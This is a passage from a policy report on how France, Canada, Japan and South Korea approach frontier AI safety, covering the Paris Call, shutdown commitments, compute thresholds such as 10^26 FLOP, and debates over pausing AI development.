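Le Monde Informatique's *Appel à renforcer le contrôle de l'IA* put France's absence from the Call for Control in its headline. The government is not known to have explained the absence. Protecting Mistral is an unlikely motive, since the AI Act already requires a company in Paris to do most of what the Call asks. It seems more likely that France preferred to lead with its own initiatives, as its Security Council meeting was two days away and its declaration came in November. France later joined the Call for Control, which the Paris Call cites among the efforts it builds on.

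No known statement by Macron, Barrot or any other French minister supports or opposes a pause or a compute cap. Macron has spoken of banning AI, but only for particular uses. *Chatbots, jouets connectés* (Loupia, 2026) reports that in November he told the newspaper Les Échos that if some uses of AI put children at risk, "then it must be banned". Such a ban would stop a company from selling a chatbot in a toy, but not from training the underlying model. This fits the distinction France drew in 2023 between the uses of AI and the technology itself.

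The demand for a halt came from campaigners. The French group Pause IA called a march in Paris for 14 November, from the American embassy to the Chinese one, to demand a treaty that would stop the AI race, which those two countries' governments could do (Boero (2026), in *Une marche pour arrêter la course l'IA va traverser Paris*).

### What the signers of the Paris Call promised

Macron gathered about fifty people in Paris and by video on 9 November, including Altman, Amodei and Microsoft president Brad Smith. The Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) gives the full text, which has three parts.

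Governments, researchers and developers will build a common framework for testing frontier models and managing their risks. It covers misuse in cyberattacks and in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, as well as loss of control over models that act on their own. The signers will publish non-sensitive results in a standard format and set up a public repository, which could hold test methods and risk assessments. This would help countries with no testing institute compare models without relying on each company's own account.

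On accountability, the signers commit to "strict compliance" with safety standards that competent national authorities have set or recognised. That promise depends on such standards existing. In the EU, the AI Act supplies them. In the United States, where most frontier models come from, Trump's executive order of June 2026 asks developers to voluntarily provide up to 30 days of access before release and expressly rules out compulsory licensing, as Tanner and colleagues note. An American company could therefore keep the promise at home without doing much.

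Governments also recognise that the law should clarify who is responsible for large-scale damage, including damage across borders. One stated aim is to give AI companies legal certainty. Clarifying the law could increase or reduce the companies' liability, and the Future of Life Institute had warned in September against shielding them from it.

The signers commit to sharing information and building early-warning systems for serious cyber and control incidents. On incident reporting, they only "recognize the value" of stronger reporting and say they will explore whether a new mechanism would help. Governments make one firm promise in this area, which is to give whistleblowers confidential channels and protect them from retaliation.

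The developers' commitments are weaker than the Call for Control on independent evaluation, which the leaders in September wanted to be mandatory. In Paris the developers agreed to support it "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", and in a manner consistent with existing arrangements, so a company that already admits a few testers need not admit more. This weaker wording was probably needed to get the companies to sign. The commitments are stronger in scope, because the September text dealt only with tests before deployment, while the Paris Call also covers earlier work inside the laboratory.

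### A brake in the company's hands

Developers commit to put in place "fail-safe mechanisms to shut down model operations within their control". The commitment applies during training and internal use as well as after release, and the text gives "restrictions, pauses or shutdowns" as examples. Neither of the autumn's joint texts mentions a pause anywhere else.

Under the Paris Call, the developer of the 2 × 10^27 FLOP run described in the first section must have a way to stop it. Nobody else may order the developer to stop, and no test result obliges it to. If it does stop, its rivals can continue.

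| | Shutdown commitment in the Paris Call | Pause imposed by states |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides to stop | The developer | Governments |
| What triggers the stop | Nothing stated | A level that governments set in advance |
| Who has to stop | One company, for its own models | Every developer above the level |
| When work resumes | When the developer chooses | When the term ends or governments agree |
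| Penalty for carrying on | None | Whatever the law or treaty provides |

The Paris Call cites the commitments made at the Seoul summit in May 2024 as groundwork, but it does not repeat a clause that went further. In Seoul, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral and other companies agreed to set thresholds for severe risk and to commit "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep it below them. Each company chose its own thresholds and judged its own compliance, but the promise at least tied a dangerous result to a consequence.

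The words "within their control" also matter because Mistral and Black Forest Labs publish the weights of many of their models, which lets anyone download and run them. A company cannot switch off a copy on somebody else's computer, so for these models the brake works only until release. The developers acknowledge that users can also strip the safeguards out of such models, but promise only to recognise the importance of addressing this danger while keeping the benefits of open models.

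A reliable way to stop a model is still worth having, because a government's order to pause would fail in practice if a developer could not halt a run partway or find every internal copy of a model. The Hugging Face break-in involved an unreleased model, which shows why internal use belongs in the clause. But the Paris Call, like the Call for Control, does not list dangerous abilities that would oblige a developer to stop, so France's signature places it in the category "backs testing and reporting", alongside Norway and Finland.

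### Who signed, and who stayed away

Nine governments appear on the Dutch list of 10 November: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. The nine companies are Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and Synthesia.

The list changed within a day. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) names ten companies and six governments, omitting Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. The tenth company, Sakana AI of Tokyo, is missing from the Dutch list, and no explanation is known. The Canadian version also names four supporters from research and civil society, including Yoshua Bengio's organisation, LawZero.

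In the Canadian version, the participants agree that results are urgently needed in transparency, incident reporting and risk management. The Dutch version and the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) add "verification" to that list. The addition is welcome because any pause among rivals would need verification, but none of the three commitments addresses it.

Britain signed the Paris Call after refusing to sign the 2025 Paris summit's statement, which it considered too weak on security. The new text directly addresses cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control. Germany, which signed the Call for Control, did not sign the Paris Call, and neither did Italy.

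The United States, China, Google and Meta, whose participation would matter most for any future limit, did not sign the Paris Call, according to *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026). The US government did not sign even though its Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the discussions. Musk's xAI did not sign either. Macron wrote afterwards that he had obtained commitments "from everyone" on evaluation, alerts and responsibility, which overstates what happened.

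The French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA) told Stanciuc that the declaration is too weak, mainly because the signers set no shared limits on risk. CeSIA had helped organise a 2025 appeal for international red lines on AI by the end of 2026, so it was judging the text against its own goal. Its criticism is still right about the wording. Companies that test by a common method but set their own limits can reach opposite decisions about equally dangerous models.

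### Building while signing

Macron also treats AI as a matter of national power. On 14 October he devoted a whole defence council meeting to it, which Loupia (2026), in *Emmanuel Macron place l'IA au rang du nucléaire et de l'espace*, compared with the attention France gives to nuclear weapons and space. Loupia also noted that the National Assembly had still not debated the bill that would impose the EU's cybersecurity duties on French companies, almost two years after the deadline.

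On 2 December France, Finland, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Poland launched the European Future AI Initiative with the European Commission. They will pool public computing power and private investment to create a research laboratory for sovereign AI, meaning AI under European control (Élysée's *L'Europe lance EFAI* (2026)). Three of the seven states had signed the Paris Call less than a month before.

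A pause on systems more powerful than today's best would give such a laboratory time to catch up, and Aguirre's ceiling would leave it room to grow for years if it started small. A limit on hardware would affect it immediately because it depends on pooled public machines.

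## Canada: signing both texts while building its own computing capacity

Canada is one of five governments that signed the Call for Control at its launch and then the Paris Call. Like France, it has a company that trains its own general-purpose models, Toronto-based Cohere, which also signed the Paris Call. An earlier Canadian government proposed an AI bill that included a power to stop a system. Neither joint text includes such a power.

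### The bill that lapsed

Justin Trudeau's government introduced the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act (AIDA) in June 2022 as part of a larger privacy bill. Companies would have had to assess and reduce the risks of "high-impact" AI systems, and the worst offenders could have been fined up to 5 per cent of worldwide revenue. The minister could also have ordered a company to stop using or offering a high-impact system if there were reasonable grounds to believe it posed a serious risk of imminent harm. In late 2023 the government proposed amendments to cover general-purpose models like the ones behind ChatGPT.

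The stop order would have let a minister compel a company to withdraw a model. It covered use and supply but not training, and it relied on the minister's judgement rather than a FLOP threshold or a list of dangerous abilities. Critics complained that the bill left the meaning of "high-impact" to later regulations. A House of Commons committee was still studying the bill when Trudeau suspended Parliament on 6 January 2025, which killed all pending legislation. Developers were left with a voluntary code from 2023.

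Mark Carney, who succeeded Trudeau in March 2025, did not revive the act. In May he made Evan Solomon, a former broadcaster, Canada's first AI minister. Within weeks, Solomon said the country would stop "over-indexing on warnings and regulation" and promised "light, tight, right" rules. He has since put forward narrower measures. In November, Jäger asked him about safeguards for *Minister shares concerns about 'frontier of AI'* (2026). Solomon listed a right to have personal data deleted, rules against deepfakes and surveillance pricing (setting a customer's price from personal data), and a new digital regulator that would "have teeth". He did not mention a duty to test frontier models before release, although Carney had signed an appeal for one seven weeks earlier.

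### Money for compute

In December 2024 Trudeau's government promised up to C$2 billion over five years for private data centres, a public supercomputer and a fund to help smaller companies buy computing time. It also offered Cohere up to C$240 million. Carney's first budget, in November 2025, proposed C$925.6 million over five years for public AI infrastructure.

A national AI strategy, "AI for All", followed in June 2026, with data protection and wider use of AI as its priorities (Campbell, 2026, *Canada Prime Minister Mark Carney announces questionable national AI strategy*). Stan (2026), in *Canada unveils $2.3bn AI strategy with papal nudge on safety*, reported targets of 250,000 jobs and a national supercomputer by 2031, but no timetable for safety regulation. Ha (2026) noted the same gap in *PM Carney government’s AI strategy pledges thousands of jobs, lacks safety details*. Conservatives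 and independent experts told reporters that the 50-page document was "very short on details" (Global News, *5 things missing from Canada’s AI strategy, from timelines to job impacts*).

Carney justified the spending by arguing that Canada had been slow to adopt AI and that the technology could be "weaponised" against Canadians (AFP's *Canada PM unveils AI strategy, warns of foreign dominance* (2026)). Solomon also argued that the country needs sovereign alternatives to foreign digital services, in an interview with Nichols (*Minister Evan Solomon on why Ottawa wants Canadians to adopt AI* (2026)). For safety, the strategy gave C$50 million to the Canadian AI Safety Institute, which evaluates models. In September the government added C$150 million for LawZero, Yoshua Bengio's non-profit. Together, the two sums equal less than a tenth of the strategy's $2.3 billion.

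Some rough arithmetic shows how much a cap would cost Canada. Suppose the whole C$925.6 million, about US$660 million, went on chips of the H100's class, at US$45,000 each including servers and a share of the building:

- US$660 million ÷ US$45,000 ≈ 15,000 chips
- 2.9 million chip-days ÷ 15,000 chips ≈ 190 days for a run of 10^26 FLOP
- ten times as long, or a little over five years, for a run of 10^27 FLOP

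Aguirre's cap of 10^27 FLOP per run would therefore barely constrain such a machine, though newer chips would bring it closer to the limit. A hardware limit like the one Yudkowsky and Soares suggested would put it under international monitoring as soon as it opened. Canada could accept a ceiling on training runs for several years with little disruption, but a ceiling on hardware would affect the centre of its industrial policy.

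Canada's compute policy focuses on expanding supply. Its closest thing to a restraint is a set of voluntary principles for building data centres. Solomon announced them in early September after a growing public backlash, as The Canadian Press noted in *AI minister says solutions exist after Anthropic researcher quits over safety fears* (2026). A company could presumably follow such principles and still train a model of any size.

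### From Davos to Evian

On 20 January 2026 Carney told the World Economic Forum in Davos that the old international order had broken down and that middle powers had to act together or have others decide for them. In his one sentence on AI, he said Canada was cooperating with like-minded democracies so as not to be "forced to choose between hegemons and hyperscalers". Hyperscalers are the companies that run the largest data centres, such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google. He was worried about who controls AI, not how fast it should be developed.

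In June a US export ban forced Anthropic to shut down two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Carney told reporters in Ireland on 14 June that this "can happen with over-reliance on certain models", and that nobody had done anything wrong. He compared the danger to the links between banks in 2008, when he was governor of the Bank of Canada (Stan, 2026, *Canada's Carney compares Anthropic shutdown to 2008 financial crisis*). Carney treated the episode as a lesson about dependence, but it also showed that a government can take a frontier model out of use, which is part of what enforcing a pause would require. If the US can switch models off without asking its allies, those allies have a reason to want a say in any future pause and to build their own models.

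A few days later, at the G7 summit in Evian, the chief executives of Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led coalition against the risks of AI. Carney reportedly agreed that the United States could lead one. BetaKit's *AI experts want a middle-power coalition to set safety guardrails* drew on CNBC's reporting for this remark, so it is much weaker evidence of Canada's position than a signature. The remark also seems to conflict with what Carney said at Davos, although a coalition without the United States could not inspect most of the companies that matter, and agreeing that the United States could lead does not commit Canada to follow. The proposed coalition was meant to manage risk, so accepting the idea did not amount to supporting a pause.

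### A stability board for AI

By September Trump had rejected the warnings, and Carney told Bloomberg that it would make sense to set up an international "technology stability board" modelled on the Financial Stability Board (The Canadian Press' *As the debate over AI’s safety rages on around the world* (2026)). The G20 created that board after the 2008 financial crisis, and Carney chaired it from 2011 to 2018. Its members watch for weaknesses in the financial system, agree on standards and review one another's compliance. It cannot compel anyone to follow the standards, so national regulators have to enforce them.

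Each year the board also lists the banks whose failure would do the most damage worldwide. These banks must hold extra capital, and the most important must hold the most. Like a compute threshold, the rule adds duties as size grows but sets no maximum size, so an AI board that copied it closely would leave the largest training runs legal.

One clear attraction of the comparison is that the United States and China both belong to the Financial Stability Board. Norway and Finland, which launched the Call for Control, do not, so they might be left out of a body built the same way. The harder problem is that the board's standards had effect because governments frightened by the 2008 financial crisis wrote them into law, and the US government of 2026 does not want the AI rules such a body would set.

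On 22 September Solomon discussed an international AI safety organisation with his G7 counterparts (Karadeglija, *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization*, 2026). The next day a reporter asked whether Canada was taking a leadership role. Solomon said Canada was "advocating alongside our partners" and pointed to domestic bills, including proposed rules for chatbots. He claimed a "very leading" role only for the investment in Bengio's work (The Canadian Press, *AI minister says Canada working ‘alongside’ partners on AI safety*, 2026).

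In November Solomon told Jäger that countries would use the board to cooperate on testing, evaluation, incident reporting "and model release". Cooperation on release could matter most, because if member states agreed on when a company may release a model, they would have a say in a decision that both joint texts leave to the company. Solomon did not say whether the board could delay a release or only discuss it.

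The Paris Call presents testing as a way to get people to use more AI, a reason for signing that fits Canadian policy well. In the version that the Prime Minister of Canada published, the signers say their ambition is to lay "the necessary foundations for safe adoption", and add that no state, company or international organisation can manage all the risks alone.

The following week, Carney told the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit in Shenzhen that the lack of global AI governance was an "enormous risk", citing dangers to the economy, biosecurity, democracy and human dignity (Euronews' *Carney warns lack of global governance on AI an ‘enormous risk’* (2026)). He proposed starting with ways to monitor AI and share lessons from incidents. The day before, he and Xi Jinping had agreed to strengthen cooperation on AI governance, but they named no coordinating body or timetable (EconoTimes'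 *Carney Calls for Global AI Governance After Xi Jinping Talks* (2026)). The Prime Minister of Canada's *Prime Minister Carney advances Canada’s strategic partnership with China* (2026) put trade first. Still, no pause could work without Beijing, and a monitoring system that China accepted would be useful to anyone who later wanted a pause.

### Solomon on slowing down

Solomon has answered questions about the danger of frontier AI several times without endorsing or rejecting a pause. On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a former OpenAI researcher, resigned from Anthropic and accused both companies of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence". Solomon replied the next day that such warnings were not new and that regulatory and technical solutions existed. A week later, at a conference in Montreal, he called the growing appetite for regulation a "good thing" and, when asked whether AI posed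 an existential risk, said, "We take all the risks seriously."

In November, Jäger asked whether Canada should slow its adoption of AI, which concerns how people use the technology, not how companies develop it. Solomon's answer also addressed frontier development. He called it "a real concern" that a system might go rogue and do something its makers did not expect, then said, "To solve the alignment problem, you've got to build better AI." Of his known remarks, this is the closest to an argument against a pause.

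Solomon's argument works better against an indefinite ban than against a temporary stop. His example was Bengio's Scientist AI, a design for an AI that explains and predicts but does not pursue goals in the world. It could also act as a guard, estimating how likely another AI's planned action is to cause harm and blocking the action if the estimate is too high. Researchers could probably continue much of this work during a pause on the largest training runs, and they would have more time to finish it before somebody built the systems that the guard is meant to restrain.

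Canada and Germany have promised up to C$300 million for the project. Jäger put the joint total at $150 million, but that appears to be Canada's share alone, since Solomon described the same sum as Canada's investment.

Aidan Gomez, Cohere's chief executive, sat on the Montreal panel with Solomon, where he attacked Amodei's plan and called the request to relax competition law a red flag. He said a few Silicon Valley companies should not set the bar and then try to "pull up the ladder behind them". He also objected to people who put a 10 per cent chance on human extinction, arguing that such numbers are gut feelings that look like measurements. He is right that nobody can calculate the figure, but the break-in at Hugging Face did not depend on any estimate. Cohere also has an interest in the matter, because a deal among the leading developers could shut out smaller ones like it.

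French finance minister Roland Lescure said the same day that calls to slow down served the interests of American AI companies. No French minister is known to have come closer to opposing a slowdown.

### Pressure from outside the government

The Canadian government funds Bengio's research, but he calls for much stronger measures than it does, and his views on a moratorium are not Canadian policy. He signed the 2023 pause letter and the 2025 statement against superintelligence. In February 2024 he told a House of Commons committee that Parliament should pass AIDA quickly, even if it was imperfect, and that developers should have to register systems above a certain capability with the government. He warned that machines smarter than people might arrive within two decades, or within a few years.

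On 16 June 2026, while the G7 leaders were in Evian, policy advisers and advocates met at the British High Commission in Ottawa to discuss the latest International AI Safety Report, which Bengio oversaw. Several argued that middle powers, perhaps led by Canada, should create a body independent of the United States and China with authority over AI companies. BetaKit attended on condition that it not identify any speaker except Bengio. He said by video that Canada had a lot to gain from the AI race and a lot to lose if others used the technology unsafely, maliciously or "simply to dominate us economically".

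One adviser complained that little had followed from the Davos speech. If Carney called for a pause on AI capabilities now, the adviser said, "nothing would happen", because Canada lacked the bargaining power and needed a coalition first. That is a good reason to expect little from a Canadian appeal but a weaker reason not to make one, since Carney signed the call for mandatory testing, which has no more force in California than a call for a pause would.

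Another speaker, who had recently returned from California, said that many people working on frontier models wanted middle powers "to step up to the plate" because they did not trust the US government to act in good faith. This account is anonymous and second-hand, and it differs from what staff said publicly a few weeks later in *Pacing the Frontier*, which addressed its request to the US government.

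Carney appointed an advisory council in October, with members from research, business, investment and the public sector (Kervin 2026, *Carney names new council to advise Ottawa on AI*). Neither the council's advice nor the coalition's supporters bind him.

### How far Canada has gone

Carney's signatures place Canada in the category "backs testing and reporting". AIDA's stop order would have come close to action at a capability threshold, but it would have been triggered by a minister's view that harm was imminent, not by a test result. The government gave up that proposed power when it dropped the bill. The technology stability board could restore something similar internationally, but only if "model release" comes to mean that members can hold a model back.

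Canada already requires a regulator's approval before an AI medical device can be released. Solomon cited this rule to Jäger as evidence that Canada does regulate AI, saying that nobody can develop such a device "and just release it". Extending the rule to frontier models would let Ottawa refuse one, at least in the Canadian market, and would go a step beyond both texts Canada signed.

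## Japan and South Korea: rules for frontier models without a ceiling

Japan and South Korea both let developers train AI models of any size. South Korea has a binding law on the most powerful models, something Canada tried and failed to pass. However, South Korea is not on the Call for Control's launch list and did not sign the Paris Call, and its science minister has said that the country cannot afford to slow down. Japan signed the Paris Call, but its AI law has no penalties.

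### Japan's voluntary code

Japan used its 2023 G7 presidency to start the Hiroshima AI Process, a set of talks on shared rules for advanced AI. The talks began that May, after the leaders' summit in Hiroshima, according to Adnkronos' *Japan to Host Ministerial Meeting on AI Use in March* (2026). By October the seven governments had agreed on guiding principles and a code of conduct for developers. The code asks companies to look for risks before and after release, publish what their models can and cannot do, share information about incidents, and protect the models from theft.

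The code has no compute threshold. Its closest equivalent to a limit is a provision that companies should not develop or deploy systems in ways that pose substantial risks to safety, security or human rights. Each company decides which risks are substantial, and no regulator can punish a company that gets this wrong.

Publicity is the main pressure to comply. Since 2025, companies have been able to report to the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, on how they follow the code. The OECD publishes the reports, so outsiders can compare them, but nobody audits them.

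Japan also gathered a Friends Group of governments that support the process. In February 2026 Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi promised to extend it to more countries, including some in the Global South (Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Video Message by Prime Minister TAKAICHI at the India AI Impact Summit* (2026)). Members take on almost no obligations, so the group can grow quickly, but its size is weak evidence of how many governments would accept binding rules.

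Japan's domestic law takes the same approach. The AI Promotion Act of 2025 came fully into force that September and set up a headquarters under the prime minister, according to JD Supra's *Post Election Japan*. Ministers wanted Japan to be the easiest country in the world in which to develop and use AI. The act tells companies to cooperate with government policy and lets officials investigate when AI harms people's rights, then offer guidance or advice. It would not require a developer planning the 2 × 10^27 FLOP run from the first section to get permission or notify anyone before carrying it out in Japan.

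Takaichi has mostly discussed AI as a source of national strength. "AI will dictate our national power," she told the headquarters in December 2025, and she called for a "counteroffensive" by government and business together (*Takaichi Aims at Holding AI Summit in Japan*). In its second AI Basic Plan, published in English in July (Cabinet Office, 2026), the government worries that investment is accelerating even in smaller economies, where businesses are adopting AI rapidly. That concern gives it little reason to seek a general slowdown.

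### State testing, but later

The risk of cyberattacks has shifted Japan's position somewhat. In May 2026 Takaichi described the search for weak points in Japanese systems as a "race against time", because of what attackers could do with Anthropic's Claude Mythos model (*Responding to Mythos "Race Against Time"*). On 10 July she told the AI headquarters that the government would review the AI Promotion Act and related rules so that the state could evaluate high-performance AI. She also promised to strengthen Japan's AI Safety Institute (Prime Minister's Office [首相官邸], *人工知能戦略本部*, 2026).

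Under Japan's present act, the government relies on companies' voluntary cooperation to examine their models. A legal right of access would change that and go further than the Paris Call, in which developers support outside evaluation only "where appropriate". Takaichi did not say whether a bad evaluation result would have any consequence.

The Japanese government isn't hurrying to strengthen AI governance. On 22 October the chief cabinet secretary, Minoru Kihara, set three priorities for the end of the year: a picture of how an AI-using Japan should look in 2030, principles for regulatory reform, and a plan to speed up adoption. He asked for work on the act and the institute to continue, but left "strengthening AI governance" to be worked out in the new year (首相官邸's *ＡＩ・デジタル改革推進会議* (2026)).

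Two days earlier, the G7's digital ministers had met online to discuss AI security and the protection of young people. *G7デジタル相会合、フロンティアAIの安全で議長声明 専門ハイレベルグループ設置も選択肢* (春夏冬, 2026) reported a chair's statement on frontier AI that included setting up a high-level expert group as an option. A chair's statement commits the other governments less than a text they have all signed, so it is weak evidence of Japan's view.

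At the UN on 22 September, the day after the Call for Control came out without Japan's signature, Takaichi pointed to the Hiroshima process and said Japan wanted to host an AI summit "at the earliest opportunity" (Jahangir and Hendrix, 2026, *What Non-Western Governments Said About AI at the UN*). The government is not known to have explained why it did not sign. It may have preferred to build on a process it had started. That would have made the Paris Call easier to sign, since the Government of the Netherlands' version lists the Hiroshima process first among the efforts it builds on.

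Takaichi told the Paris meeting by video that cyberattacks and loss of control are new security problems that cross borders and make international cooperation essential. She asked for more discussion of how to promote innovation while handling risks (*Takaichi Seeks Int'l AI Cooperation at France-Hosted Meeting* (2026)). Loss of control is also the main worry of people who want a pause, so Takaichi agrees with much of their view of the problem, though she has proposed a far milder response.

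As far as is known, neither Takaichi nor any of her ministers has made a statement for or against a pause or a compute cap. Japan's signature in Paris places it at "backs testing and reporting" on the scale in the first section.

A ceiling on training runs would restrict Japan less than its ambitions suggest. The July plan directs public and private money to "vertical AI" (systems for particular industries) and "physical AI" (mainly robots), most of which need far less compute than a frontier model. But the government also supports a large domestic model, and a limit on hardware could affect that project and the data centres that run the other systems.

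### South Korea's line at 10^26 FLOP

South Korea's AI Basic Act and its enforcement decree, which fills in the details, took effect on 22 January 2026, according to the International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act*. The act sets transparency rules for generative AI, duties for "high-impact" systems in fields such as health care and hiring, and safety duties for "high-performance" AI. Only the safety duties deal specifically with frontier models.

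The decree sets the threshold at a cumulative 10^26 FLOP in training, a figure that Cooley's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026) confirms. Some accounts mistakenly give it in operations per second, which measures a machine's speed, while the decree counts all the operations used to train the system. The ministry's guidelines explain how to count these operations, including by using hardware logs (Baker Botts' *South Korean Ministry of Science and ICT Issues Package of Regulations*).

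A developer whose system falls under the safety rules has to:

1. identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life;
2. run a risk-management system that monitors safety incidents and responds to them;
3. report to the Ministry of Science and ICT on what it has done.

Korean officials described these duties as a world first, according to *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world* (Jie, 2026), but the EU and California had rules in effect earlier. The EU's duties for models above 10^25 FLOP had applied since August 2025, although the European Commission could not yet enforce them. A Californian law with the same 10^26 FLOP threshold took effect three weeks before the Korean one.

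Enforcement is light. If a developer neglects its safety duties, the ministry can investigate and order it to stop or correct the violation. The ministry can fine the developer only if it ignores the order, and the fine cannot exceed 30 million won (roughly US$20,000). The chip time for a run of 10^26 FLOP costs about $140 million by the estimate in the first section, or about 7,000 times the maximum fine. The ministry also promised "minimum necessary regulation" and a guidance period before it imposed any fines (The Asia Business Daily's *AI Basic Act Enforcement Decree Focuses on Flexibility and Promotion*).

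South Korea's compute threshold therefore triggers safety duties but does not cap training runs. A developer could carry out a run of 2 × 10^27 FLOP, twenty times the threshold, and stay within the law as long as it did the required safety work and reported it. The ministry can order a stop when a developer breaches those duties, but it cannot forbid a run because of its size or because a test has found a dangerous ability.

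### Does any Korean model reach it?

No Korean model is known to have crossed the line, and rough arithmetic suggests that the early ones were far below it. Training takes about six operations for each parameter in use and each token, or fragment of text, that the model processes. SK Telecom's A.X K1, one of the largest Korean models at the start of 2026, has 519 billion parameters but uses only about 33 billion of them for any one token. Suppose that the company trained it on 15 trillion tokens:

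- 6 × 33 billion × 15 trillion ≈ 3 × 10^24 FLOP
- 10^26 ÷ (3 × 10^24) ≈ 33

The model would have needed about 33 times as much compute to reach the Korean threshold, and it would also have been below the European one.

A.X K1 came out of a state-backed contest to build a sovereign foundation model, meaning a general-purpose model that Korean teams train themselves. In August 2025 the government chose five teams, led by Naver Cloud, LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Upstage and NC AI, and planned to eliminate some at each stage. It eliminated Naver Cloud and NC AI in January 2026. The state at first lent each team hundreds of chips. Even with 1,000 chips two and a half times as fast as the H100, a team would need about three years to reach 10^26 FLOP.

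South Korea may soon have enough chips to train a model with 10^26 FLOP. In October 2025 Nvidia announced that it would supply the country with more than 260,000 chips, about 50,000 of them for the government's programme and the rest for Samsung, SK, Hyundai and Naver. If the government used its share for one training run, it would reach 10^26 FLOP in about 58 days, even if the chips were no better than the H100. Science minister Bae Kyung-hoon has said that a separate frontier model project will follow the contest.

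For now the safety duties mostly affect foreign companies. These companies want to sell in Korea, so the duties give Seoul more influence over them than a statement alone would. But a fine of $20,000 will not change how OpenAI or Google trains a model.

Critics have attacked the threshold from opposite sides. ITIF's *One Law Sets South Korea’s AI Policy* (2025), from an American technology think tank, called compute thresholds "blunt" and argued for oversight based on how systems perform. IAPP's *South Korea's AI Act designed to be all roar no bite* criticized the ministry for narrowing the rules to reach as few companies as possible, and noted that its threshold is ten times Europe's. Both have a point. A FLOP count is a poor measure of danger, but a developer can estimate it before training begins, while tests of a model's abilities have to wait until the model exists. A law could require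 testing above a compute threshold and base any further action on the results. Korea's law has the threshold but attaches no fixed consequence to a dangerous result.

### The goal of third place

President Lee Jae Myung wants South Korea to become one of the world's top three AI powers, behind the United States and China. In September 2025 he called this a "core survival strategy" (Financial News' *President Lee* (2025)). The official plan for 2026 to 2028, 국가인공지능전략위원회's *대한민국 인공지능행동계획* (2026), includes computing infrastructure, domestic models and looser regulation among its twelve areas. The 2026 budget proposal included 10.1 trillion won for AI, about US$7 billion.

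Lee also brought industry into government. 장지연's *이재명 정부의 인공지능(AI) 진흥 정책*, a study for Germany's Friedrich Ebert Foundation, notes that he made Bae, the head of LG's AI research, science minister and Ha Jung-woo, the head of Naver's AI centre, a senior aide. Ha is now the standing vice chairman of the presidential AI strategy committee. Both men came from companies that later entered the contest. That does not make their arguments wrong, but they have spent their careers trying to catch up with American laboratories and are unlikely to be keen on a pause.

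In July 2026 Lee took the plan to San Francisco, where he promised to make Korea a core part of an "irreplaceable" global AI supply chain (Nguyen, 2026, *President Lee to make Korea 'irreplaceable' in AI supply chains*). Korean companies make much of the memory that AI chips need, so the country earns money from other countries' data centres as well as its own.

### "No room to slow down"

Bae gave the clearest answer to the slowdown debate on 16 September, four days after Amodei's essay. He wrote on social media that Korea needs "speed responsibility", not "speed control", and has no room to slow AI down now. He accepted that the investment race and AI's unpredictable risks deserve serious thought, but argued that a leading country adjusting its pace is in a completely different situation from one that is still catching up and has to create new markets (iNews24's *배경훈 부총리 "AI에 필요한 건 '속도조절'이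 아니라 '속도책임'"* (2026)). He wanted Korea to press the accelerator boldly and have brakes that work.

Bae's argument is a good one against Korea slowing down alone, but hardly anyone had proposed that. Amodei addressed the leading companies, and the usual proposals for a pause or a cap apply only to developers above a high threshold. If the United States and China stopped at that threshold, Korean companies could keep training below it and narrow the gap. Bae's distinction between leaders and followers could even support a ceiling on the leaders. He did not draw that conclusion, and he may have seen the difficulty that a country aiming for the frontier would reach the ceiling too.

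On 1 October the AI strategy committee held a seminar on the slowdown proposals. Kim Sung-hoon, the chief executive of Upstage, said that a domestic slowdown would lock in the gap with the big foreign companies and make Korea more dependent on them. He wanted Korea to obtain self-improving AI first and only then consider slowing down, in line with the global trend (서효빈 (2026), in *하정우 부위원장 "안전한 프론티어 AI 역량 확보는 선택 아닌 필수"*). But recursive self-improvement is what supporters of a slowdown fear most. If every country waits until it has the technology, the slowdown will come too late to prevent that danger.

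Other speakers were more worried. Choi Dae-seon, who runs an AI safety research centre at Soongsil University, said that the law's categories, including the one based on compute, were inadequate for managing models whose abilities are growing quickly and unpredictably. Lee Han-ul of the security company AIM Intelligence wanted Korea to be able to assess and control models independently while also pursuing international cooperation.

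Ha told the seminar that obtaining safe frontier AI was essential to reaching the top three. In *국가AI전략위 “AI 속도조절 없다”…역량 키우며 검증·통제 강화 제안*, 박 (2026) summarized the committee's position as being that Korea would not slow AI development, but would build its own frontier models and speed up verification and control even more. Ha is an official of an advisory committee and, unlike Bae, cannot commit the government.

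President Lee said the same day that Korea should push AI development and use while raising its capacity for evaluation and safety, and that new markets need new systems (Edaily's *李 “새 시장 열려면 새 시스템 필요”* (2026)). At the UN nine days earlier, he had proposed a Global AI Hub so that no country would be excluded from the basic benefits of AI. He is not known to have commented directly on a pause or a compute cap.

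South Korea is hard to place on the scale because its law and its minister's position support different placements. Bae opposes slowing Korea down, which is close to "rejects limits", but he did not argue against safety duties or against other countries slowing down. The law matters more than his post, so this report places South Korea at "backs testing and reporting".

### What happened to the Seoul promise

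In May 2024 South Korea and Britain hosted the AI Seoul Summit, where 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, xAI, the Chinese company Zhipu, and two Korean firms, Naver and Samsung. A few others joined later. The commitments worked in four steps:

1. The company sets thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable unless it had adequate safeguards.
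2. It assesses the model against those thresholds, before release and, where appropriate, before and during training.
3. It applies safeguards to keep the risk below the thresholds.
4. If the safeguards cannot do that, it does not develop or deploy the model at all.

The last step was a conditional pause. A company that kept to it would stop for as long as it lacked adequate safeguards, whatever its rivals did. The pause was voluntary, although the commitments encouraged companies to take advice on their thresholds from others, including their home governments.

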